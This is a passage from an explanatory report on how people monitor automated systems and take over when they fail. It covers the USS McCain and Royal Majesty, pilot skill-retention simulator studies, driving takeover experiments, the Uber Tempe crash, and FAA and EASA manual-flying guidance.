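It would not have solved the steering problem, because the helmsman already had a physical wheel, which was useless once the software had moved control elsewhere. A wheel can show where the operator has turned it, but not whether the rudder is responding. The Navy was also trying to make its screens more consistent. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, its chief engineer, told the same 2019 conference that sailors should not have to hunt for the ship's heading every time they moved to a different screen.

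The Navy planned to fit physical throttles on every destroyer in the McCain's class that had the same bridge system. According to TechSpot, the USS Ramage was to get them first, in the summer of 2020, and the USS Ted Stevens was to be the first new ship built with them. Training was still going on in May 2023, when sailors from the USS Fitzgerald practised with physical throttles at a Navy laboratory in Philadelphia (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). The Fitzgerald had been in a fatal collision two months before the McCain's. It is unclear how many destroyers now have the new throttles.

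### Two different failures of takeover

The Royal Majesty's officers never tried to take back control because they did not notice that they needed to, although they had more than thirty hours and any of several simple checks would have shown them. On the McCain, the helmsman noticed a problem almost at once, but the crew misdiagnosed it, and some of their responses turned the ship further towards the tanker. They had about five minutes between the captain's order and the collision, and their wrong first guess used up most of that time.

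Skill decay explains even less on the McCain than on the Royal Majesty. The destroyer's helmsman was already steering by hand, and no autopilot had been steering while the sailors grew rusty. The crew's main weakness was in operating the console, and the Navy had not taught them to use the equipment. This is closer to never-skilling, except that no machine had been doing the work in their place. Marine Corps Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017) points out that good bridge teams regularly practise for a loss of steering. The McCain's crew needed to practise, in a simulator or in open water, for a case in which the steering only seemed to be lost.

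Both crews lacked a clear sign of what was controlling the ship, much like the pilots at San Francisco whose autothrottle had stopped controlling their speed. On the Royal Majesty, the sign was two small codes in another room. On the McCain, the helmsman's wheel looked the same whether or not it was connected to the rudder. More practice at traditional navigation would have helped neither crew much, because the Royal Majesty's officers already knew how to navigate without GPS and the McCain's sailors needed to find out which station controlled the rudder.

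## Simulator tests of which flying skills pilots keep and which they lose

Accident investigators can rarely tell whether a crew had lost a skill or never had it, because nobody tested the same people beforehand. In a flight simulator, researchers can give many pilots the same failure and record each pilot's mistakes. They have found that pilots who rely on automation still handle the controls fairly well, but often lose track of where the aircraft is and what they should do next. They also control the aircraft less precisely when they have not flown by hand recently.

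### What people forget after months without practice

Much of the early research dealt with people who had stopped flying altogether. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught two groups to fly a simulator on instruments, one with five training trials and the other with ten. After four months without practice, both groups could still control the aircraft's flight path about as well as before, and any loss was too small to matter in real flying. But they had forgotten many of the steps in their procedures. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention, reports that emergency procedures were among the worst affected and that the group with more training did better throughout.

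Sitterley and Berge found much the same in 1972, when they tested people on controlling a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit. Control worsened only moderately over the first three months without practice, but people were much worse at procedures after one month. A likely reason is that pilots can see steering errors and correct them. If the nose drifts up, the pilot pushes it back down, but nothing on the instrument panel shows that the pilot has left out a step.

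People also relearn skills faster than they first learn them. Gawron cites a review from the same year which found that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the original number of training trials. An airline can book a simulator session before a pilot returns to work, but a crew that has to take over in the next ten seconds has no time to retrain.

### Sixteen 747 pilots without their automation

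Unlike people who have stopped flying, working airline pilots fly regularly, so only some of their skills go unused. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, and all said they had practised basic instrument flying a great deal in their first training. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep their skills sharp, but only two said they switched off the flight director as well that often, and none said they practised navigating without the computer that often.

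The researchers removed the automation in steps. In one condition, the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director were all on. In another, the pilots steered by hand but followed the flight director's cues. In a third, they flew without those cues, on "raw data", working out from the basic instruments how far to move the controls. In all three, the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, still showed them where to go. A second pilot working for the researchers carried out any task that the pilot being tested delegated, but gave no hints.

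Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than ten knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. During the descent towards the airport, the pilots flying on raw data left their course only once in 48 chances. On the final approach, they followed one radio beam marking the runway's centreline and another marking the glide path. One pilot drifted off the centreline beam and two drifted off the glide path. These pilots quickly noticed and abandoned the landing. Speed control was shakier, especially in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. The researchers concluded that the pilots' hand skills were a little rusty but mostly intact.

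The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, when they had to navigate with VOR stations, radio beacons on the ground that show a pilot the aircraft's bearing from them. Nearly all of the pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but many then failed to keep up with the plan. Four did not begin a descent even though they had read the new altitude aloud from the chart. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart. Seven of the sixteen were off by two nautical miles or more in judging the missed approach point, where a crew that cannot see the runway must give up the landing. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it, and only one pilot made none of these errors.

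The pilots remembered how to work the old equipment but failed to keep checking where they were and what came next, which the computer and its map display normally do for them. Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Bainbridge thought operators needed time to build up this knowledge before they could take control.

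### Three false instruments

The pilots in the same experiment also faced three instrument failures: an altimeter that lagged behind the aircraft's true altitude, a heading indicator that was wrong, and a blockage that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. The researchers had disabled the warnings that would normally have alerted the pilots. The table shows how many of the sixteen pilots managed each part of the takeover, according to Casner and colleagues.

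| Failure | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Lost control of height, heading or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) | 13 (81%) | 12 (75%) strayed more than 300 feet |
| Wrong heading | 15 (94%) | 10 (63%) | 9 (56%) | 6 (38%) left the assigned heading |
| False airspeed | 16 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 15 (94%) | 15 (94%) set off the stall warning |

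Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. Fewer looked at the other instruments, although in the altimeter and heading failures the cockpit had other working ones. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. Seven of the eleven who checked one also strayed, perhaps because some of them checked too late.

The airspeed failure is the closest to what happened on Air France 447. All but one of the sixteen pilots diagnosed it, but all but one also flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker. Half set it off at least four times, and one did so thirteen times. At the first warning, fourteen pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. The published results do not show when each pilot diagnosed the failure, so some may have done so only after several warnings.

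These results complicate the claim that pilots keep their hand-flying skills. The pilots flew accurately when they had a reliable speed to aim for, but struggled when they had to decide how to fly without one. A pilot who doesn't think to use the memorised drill for unreliable airspeed can handle the aircraft well and still come close to a stall.

Seven of the pilots said their airlines' refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine in any of the three failures. A comparison this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. But Casner and colleagues suggested that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would fit the low-altitude airspeed exercise that did so little to help the Air France crew.

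### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots to classify what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot flying, and about 7% of the time when they flew by hand on raw data. A companion study from the same simulator sessions, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that although designers meant automation to give pilots more time to plan ahead, the pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods.

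The more often pilots' thoughts wandered, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of .56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and the more stall warnings they set off when airspeed readings failed (.76). Casner and colleagues found no such link with errors in controlling the aircraft by hand. They suggested that pilots keep their mental skills by following along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they don't.

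That explanation is plausible, but with only sixteen pilots the estimates are rough, and the true value of the first correlation could reasonably be anywhere from about .1 to .8. It is also unclear whether years of daydreaming weakened some pilots' navigation or whether pilots who were never good at following a flight also tend to daydream more. To find out, researchers would have to have some pilots monitor more actively for months and then compare their test results with those of other pilots.

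### Precision and recent practice

Researchers who measured hand control more finely found that it does suffer from lack of practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets fly an approach by hand on raw data, and recorded how far they strayed from the radio beams. The long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

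In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had earlier compared two groups at opposite extremes of total experience and recent practice. The 27 long-haul captains averaged 15,000 flying hours but had made only about three landings each in the previous month. The 30 short-haul first officers averaged 3,400 hours and had made about seventeen. Both groups flew in the early hours of the morning, and the autopilot failed after they had abandoned one approach to Munich. On the next approach, seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed by more than one dot on the display's scale, the limit for a pilot's licence. The captains' average error was more than twice the first officers'.

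In both studies the researchers selected pilots at random, because skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer for a test of their flying. In the earlier study the airline scheduled the test as part of the pilots' duties, and the only two volunteers replaced captains who were ill. But the captains were on average twenty years older than the first officers, and they flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. Haslbeck and Hoermann's study included short-haul captains and long-haul first officers, and the fleet was still the strongest predictor, so age and rank are less likely explanations. Aircraft size could still account for some of the difference, because long-haul pilots generally fly larger aircraft. The two studies may also have many pilots in common, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

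Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, avoided the problem of different aircraft by testing 66 pilots from a single Boeing 737 fleet at a mainly short-haul airline. They flew an approach on raw data in a crosswind with one engine shut down, then abandoned it because they could not see the runway. Examiners graded 22% as tolerable but limited, although none had failed the licence check they took just before. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily (the correlation with speed variation was -.44). Total flying hours were not significantly related to any aspect of performance.

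Ebbatson compared recent practice with more than seventy measures of performance, so about four would have appeared significant by chance. Twelve were significant, and all of them linked more recent practice to smoother or more accurate flying. The finding about speed matters most, given how many of the accidents involved a loss of speed. But pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand, and some may practise more because they are already good at it, which would make practice seem more helpful than it is. The comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots is less affected by this problem, because the number of landings they make depends largely on the airline's routes.

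Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported even lower scores. Thirty pilots from US airlines flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's licence. The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 for take-offs to less than 2.4 for holding (flying an oval pattern around a fixed point while waiting for clearance). Airline pilots rarely if ever fly holding patterns on raw data.

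Gillen found no significant difference between the pilots of large long-haul jets and those of smaller ones, which seems to contradict Haslbeck and Hoermann. He suggests that the long-haul pilots' greater experience of older aircraft made up for making fewer landings. A simpler possibility is that the test could not detect the difference. It compared 12 pilots with 18 on a five-point scale, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann tested four times as many pilots and recorded every deviation.

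Pilots seem to sense that their skills have declined without knowing how far, so an airline cannot rely on them to ask for practice when they need it. About four in five of Gillen's pilots agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined, but all thought they could still fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% felt that automation had weakened their manual flying.

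### Pilots who had been away for a year or more

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study sponsored by the FAA, looked at mental skills after longer breaks from flying. It compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Each flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in an A320 or a Boeing 737, with the automation available. The researchers analysed what the pilots said and did as they planned the flight, managed their speed and dealt with requests from air traffic control.

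Pilots' knowledge of the automatic systems appeared to fade most, including how the flight management computer, autopilot and autothrottle work together and what the mode displays mean. They kept their knowledge of basic flight controls and engines, and of local matters such as the terrain around Phoenix. Pilots who had been away longest collected information, combined it and made estimates slightly less often, and these skills seemed more fragile than planning, predicting or communicating.

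Supervising automation is therefore also a skill that people can lose. A pilot with good manual flying skills who forgets what a mode display means could still make the mistake the crew at San Francisco made. Practising only with the automation off would not prevent this.

Some weaknesses were unrelated to time away. Half of the pilots had trouble programming or checking a holding pattern, and the current pilots were no better at this than the others. Researchers who tested only the pilots who had been away would have wrongly blamed the break. Holding was also the weakest manoeuvre in Gillen's study, where pilots flew it by hand. Lubold and colleagues tested only four pilots from each group in each type of aircraft and relied heavily on interpreting what pilots said, so their ranking of the skills is tentative.

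Hand control seems to survive long breaks better. In a 1973 experiment that Gawron describes, fifteen naval aviators made simulated landings on an aircraft carrier. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than current pilots, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than those away for one. With so few aviators, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between one and two years away.

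### Why the results differ

The two studies' results on hand control differ less than their descriptions suggest. Casner and colleagues described the skill as mostly intact, while Haslbeck and colleagues called their result "a dramatic finding". Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off the beam only when the needle reached the end of its scale, far beyond the one-dot limit for a licence. Two or three of their sixteen pilots (13 to 19 percent) did this, not far below the 26 percent of long-haul captains who exceeded the stricter limit in the test by Haslbeck and colleagues.

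The tasks also differed in difficulty. Ebbatson's pilots flew with a failed engine, Gillen's had no briefing, and those in the Munich scenario were flying at the end of a night. Casner's pilots made few errors on a routine approach but more in the hurried climb after abandoning an approach. An easy test can therefore miss a loss of skill that a harder one would reveal, and taking back control in a real emergency would probably be harder than any of these tests.

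Navigation and hand control are difficult to compare because a missed turning point and a wandering needle can't be measured on the same scale. Most pilots in the 747 experiment also sometimes steered by hand, but none navigated without the computer, so their navigation might have been worse because they had neglected it more, not because mental skills are more fragile. But in the older experiments, participants went without practice in both kinds of skill for the same length of time, and they still lost procedures faster than control.

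The 747 pilots were also volunteers, and on average they had done about a quarter of their flying in aircraft without a flight management computer. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply if airlines cut back on initial training in basic flying. Younger pilots who never learned these skills thoroughly would have less to retain, a risk called never-skilling.

### Which skills go first

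Experiments several decades apart, using different methods, best support the view that pilots lose their grasp of procedures and their running mental picture of a flight before they lose basic aircraft-handling skills. It is also fairly well established that precise hand control depends more on recent practice than on total experience, although much of the modern evidence comes from a few airlines.

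Much less is known about how fast these skills fade. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review that pooled results from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of them covering short breaks from practice. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) cites the 747 experiment for a specific rate of decline over four months without practice. But the experiment could not have measured such a rate, because its pilots were all still flying and the researchers tested them only once.

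It is also uncertain how much of the weakness automation caused. None of the main modern studies included a group of airline pilots who had never used automation, or tested the same pilots before and after they started using it. The nearest comparison is a 1995 simulator study by Veillette, cited by Haslbeck and colleagues, in which pilots accustomed to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal flight path than pilots accustomed to conventional ones. This supports the idea that automation erodes skill, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

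Noticing the problem held up best of the three parts of a takeover, but the tests made it easier than it is in routine flying. The 747 pilots knew they were in an experiment and had a fault to find within a few hours, while the crews who missed a falling airspeed at Amsterdam and San Francisco were on ordinary flights. A pilot who reliably spots a fault in the simulator may still miss one after months in which nothing has gone wrong.

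## Laboratory and driving experiments on watching a machine and taking over

A person can take over badly after watching a machine for less than an hour. In most laboratory experiments on this, students learn a task, leave it to an automatic system, and then have to catch the system's failures or do the task themselves. They can hardly have forgotten a task they learned so recently, so if they do worse than people who kept working by hand, they were probably attending to something else or had lost track of the situation.

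### Missed failures and slower decisions

The vigilance research that Bainbridge cited goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its rare double steps. Later researchers studied people who had to back up a machine that did the monitoring.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a simple flight simulation in half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they were supposed to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures than people with the changeable one. But when participants had only the engine to monitor, they detected failures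 very well, however reliable the system was.

Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do. Someone with two tasks that need constant attention has a good reason to stop checking a third that seems to run without help. That makes complacency hard to remove through training. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

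People who notice a failure may still be slow to deal with it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system, a program that offers advice from stored rules, for a navigation task. When the system failed and they had to decide for themselves, people who had relied on it more heavily took longer and had poorer situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had been passively receiving answers instead of working them out. People who kept some control over the decisions were less affected, which led to the popular advice that a medium level of automation is best.

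### How much the machine does

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that the more a system does, the more it helps while it works and the worse people perform when it fails. They compare automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it grows. They base their argument on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

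The experiments measured such different things that the researchers could not simply average the results. Instead, they ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from -1 to 1. More automation generally went with better performance on routine work (an average of .51), but with worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand after a breakdown (-.34) and with worse situation awareness (-.29). The results varied, however, and only five of the nine experiments that tested people after a breakdown found that more automation made their performance worse.

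The type of help seemed to matter more than the amount. A hospital system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. The meta-analysis found the sharpest trade-off between systems that only inform or diagnose and systems that also choose what to do. In experiments that compared the two types, the average was .68 for routine work and -.90 after a breakdown. One explanation is that people remember what they have worked out for themselves better than what they have been shown, so someone who chooses each action keeps better track of the situation.

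The -.90 is striking, but it comes from only two experiments, because the others that made this comparison did not test people after a breakdown. Both experiments were also partly the work of researchers who wrote the meta-analysis. The idea fits Endsley and Kiris's result but needs more evidence.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Only three of the 18 experiments tested experts. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that findings from simple tasks may not predict how people manage a power plant, because simple and complex systems differ in kind. They then examined the question with professionals.

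In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning report on licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Eight crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with three increasing degrees of help from a computer that ran the procedure. In every scenario a valve failed to close. As the computer did more, the crews' situation awareness improved and they handled the failure no worse.

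Wickens and his colleagues replied that this was not a proper test because the valve had failed, not the computer, and a working computer might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the computer could not move on to its next step while the valve was stuck, so the crew had to step in. The crew of Air France 447 also had to take over from an autopilot that had not broken down.

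Wickens and colleagues' criticism of the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. The critics point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop when the computer did more.

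Eight crews could easily have been too few to reveal a real effect on performance. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection by adding data from two more scenarios, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect, and again found none. But each crew met a stuck valve four times, so the fault can hardly have surprised them after the first time. The researchers say the crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the solution.

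The trade-off is therefore fairly well supported for students doing simple tasks, but unproven for trained crews who work as a team with good procedures.

### How long drivers take

Driving has produced far more takeover experiments than any other field. With partial automation, a car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. With conditional automation, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound, a message or a vibration. Researchers normally measure takeover time from that request, or from when a hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control.

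Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, long enough for a car at 120 kilometres per hour to travel about 90 metres. The averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of that range reflects how long drivers chose to take rather than how long they needed, since the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

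The table shows how much various conditions changed the average takeover time when researchers compared them within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone, instead of having free hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with free hands instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Having a long time to respond instead of a short time | 1.35 seconds slower |
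| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |

Using a handheld phone delays a driver's takeover much more than using a screen mounted in the car, perhaps because the driver has to put the phone down before taking the wheel. Conversation seems to delay takeover less than traffic does. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, a phone call added less than 0.4 seconds to younger drivers' average takeover time, while dense traffic added about 0.9 seconds.

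The effect of a first takeover is worrying because a driver on a real road may go months without having to take over. In many experiments, the same person takes over several times within an hour, so the average takeover times are probably shorter than they would be in a real emergency. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also warn that averages hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

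Takeovers in real cars aren't always slower, though. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. The drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been watching a film would take over.

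It is less clear how much drivers neglect the road when they are still supposed to watch it. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but others did not.

### Why touching the wheel is not regaining control

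A driver can grab the wheel before understanding why they need to take over. Liang and colleagues found that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position barely changes between situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel.

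That input only begins the takeover. A driver can respond quickly and still crash by swerving into an occupied lane. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast drivers responded, not how well, so 2.72 seconds cannot be taken as a safe amount of warning.

Many experiments have given distracted drivers seven seconds between the request to take over and the moment the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. Some researchers doubt that this is enough, because drivers still had poor situation awareness. Liang and colleagues compared the warning times recommended in ten studies with the response times of the drivers in those studies. On average, the drivers responded in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning left them another six seconds to steady the car and deal with the hazard. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car would travel nearly 290 metres between the warning and the end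 of those six seconds.

The six-second figure is rough. Eight of the ten studies recommended the longest warning they had tested or an even longer one, and several had tested only two lengths. An experiment that finds seven seconds better than four cannot show whether drivers need five or ten.

Earlier warnings are not always better, since drivers may think a very early request is a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict how long a particular driver will need to take over, partly from cameras that track where the driver is looking, and then add a margin. This seems sensible, but it works only for hazards that the car can detect in advance.

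### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to watch the road and step in. According to the NTSB's investigation, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late for the car to stop. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard in such an emergency and relied on the operator to do so.

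The operator had been looking at a phone on and off throughout the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact. The average driver in Zhang and colleagues' experiments took well over twice that long to respond, even though drivers there usually had a warning. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, leaving one person to stay alert for hours while monitoring a system that usually needed no help. The operator was still wrong to watch a phone, but a company that relies on a person as a safeguard has to check that the safeguard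 is working.

### Lost attention and lost skill

The Tempe operator still knew how to brake. Someone who has only looked away can look back in about a second and then needs several more to understand the traffic. Understanding a complicated system can take much longer, as it did for Bainbridge's plant operators, but they already had the skill and needed only time and information.

People who have lost the skill to handle the controls need practice before an emergency. An earlier warning helps them much less than it helps people who aren't watching, for whom practice does little.

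A person who has supervised a machine for years may have lost both attention and skill. An alarm may get their attention, and a good display may help them see what has gone wrong, but they may still be unable to fix it.

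## What regulators asked airlines to do about manual flying

Bainbridge recommended practice as a remedy for plant operators' lost skill, and since 2013 aviation regulators have recommended something similar to airlines. Regulators have made some simulator exercises compulsory but have only encouraged practice on ordinary flights. Nobody has shown that pilots now fly by hand more than before.

### The first alert and the audit

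In January 2013 the FAA warned airlines in *Manual Flight Operations*, a one-page safety alert, that a recent analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert contains no figures. The FAA thought that continuous use of autopilots and autothrottles could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when an aircraft got into trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when they were not busy and were outside the crowded airspace above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may pass 1,000 feet above one another instead of 2,000. It also noted that pilots on flights with extra crew, such as Air France 447, may get little practice. Airlines did not have to follow this advice.

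That September a working group from government, industry and universities published a much longer study, the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The group had reviewed accidents, incidents and routine flights, and interviewed manufacturers and airlines. It found weaknesses in how pilots recovered from stalls, managed speed and height, and handled the aircraft after taking over from the automation. Some relied too much on automatic systems and were reluctant to intervene. The group wanted the FAA to set standards that gave pilots chances to practise manual flying and had examiners test it directly.

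The group also saw that this might not happen, because accidents had become so rare that the cost of new safety rules was hard to justify. The training that Bainbridge wanted for highly reliable plants is hard to justify for the same reason. The group's evidence also had a gap, because few data sources record when pilots handle a problem successfully.

In November 2013 the FAA published a rule that made some manual flying practice compulsory, and it gave airlines until 2019 to comply. Under the rule, airline pilots must practise hand-flown departures and arrivals in a simulator, along with slow flight, flight without reliable airspeed, bounced landings, and recovery from stalls and other loss of control. The list includes both problems that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle, unreliable airspeed and a stall.

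The FAA did not check whether its alert had worked, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. The auditors visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the nine specified in its initial simulator programme how long pilots should spend flying by hand.

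Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This resembles the FAA's advice, but the airline's managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Formal tests did not necessarily reveal weak manual flying skills either. A pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the risk of a mistake that would count against them. The examiner therefore learns little about how well these pilots fly without it.

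Pilots also need to practise watching the automation, but only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it, beyond listening for the calls pilots are supposed to make aloud.

The auditors asked the FAA to develop measures of monitoring skill and standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual practice. The FAA rejected measures as a basis for training, though it offered to define the monitoring pilot's duties. It agreed to the request for standards and said its 2013 rule already met that request. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough, which seems a fair objection.

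### From short spells to whole flights

Training had also prepared pilots poorly to stop using the automation when they needed to. In January 2017 the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, a group of industry experts that advises the FAA, described the problem in *Manual Recovery From Unintended Autoflight States*. When an automatic system did something unexpected, instructors tended to teach pilots which other button to press, and spent little time teaching them to switch the system off and correct the flight path by hand. The committee wanted one pilot to fly the aircraft while the other worked out what the automation was doing. One exercise it suggested was a visual approach with the autothrottle in a mode that leaves the thrust fixed, which is very close to what happened to Asiana 214.

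The FAA issued a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, in May 2017. The agency now encouraged pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. The captain was to decide each time, after considering the weather, traffic, the crew's experience and anything else that might add to the workload. The FAA advised airlines against blanket rules, such as a ban on manual flying at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them.

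Researchers know too little about how fast flying skills fade to say how many hours of manual flying a pilot needs, which is a good reason to avoid quotas. But without a minimum, an airline cannot tell whether it has done enough, and a captain can nearly always find a reason to leave the autopilot on.

In its 2022 circular on flight path management, the FAA repeated most of this advice at greater length, again without legal force. It added that pilots know many of the standard hand-flown simulator exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill. Casner and colleagues had raised a similar concern after testing the 747 pilots. The FAA suggested including less familiar exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight directors, no autothrottle and no guidance from air traffic control.

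### Why the European regulator is more cautious

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shares the FAA's concern but is warier of practice with passengers on board. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of a bulletin first issued in April 2013, EASA accepts that continuous use of automation could weaken manual skills, and encourages airlines to include hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. But it wrote that the FAA's circular suggests the possibility of extensive manual flying in normal operations, whereas EASA wants the conditions carefully assessed first. The bulletin isn't binding, and EASA decided the concern did not justify a safety directive.

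The two regulators differ mainly over how much to leave to the captain. Both ask airlines to assess the risks, but the FAA wants the captain to decide on the day. EASA wants each airline to describe the conditions for flying by hand clearly in its manual, watch its flight data for any increase in deviations, and adjust the policy if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

EASA has reason to be cautious, because practising manual flying itself carries a risk. An autopilot usually holds height and speed more steadily than a person and frees both pilots to watch the traffic and weather. When one pilot flies by hand, small errors become more likely and the crew has less attention left to notice them.

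Whether manual flying practice makes passengers safer could be a close question, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the automation unexpectedly hands back control once in 10,000 flights, and regular practice cuts the chance of a crash afterwards from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Practice then prevents one crash per 20 million flights. If practice itself causes crashes more often than that, passengers are worse off. Nobody seems to have measured either risk, and crashes are too rare for any airline to do so by counting them, so EASA's request to track small deviations makes sense.

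For quiet arrivals in good weather, though, the FAA probably has the better case. Pilots already take off and land by hand, with little room for error, so another ten minutes of manual flying on the way down should add little risk. It may also help, since pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately in the simulator studies. In crowded airspace or bad weather, the two regulators largely agree that pilots should use the automation.

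### What stops pilots from practising

Permission from a regulator does not help a pilot whose employer forbids manual flying. In late 2025, Sunjoo Advani, who runs the consultancy International Development of Technology, presented a survey of airlines on this subject, in a presentation developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA, one of the leaders of the 2013 working group. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that chief pilots and training managers answered the survey, and gives the number of airlines as both 22 and 23.

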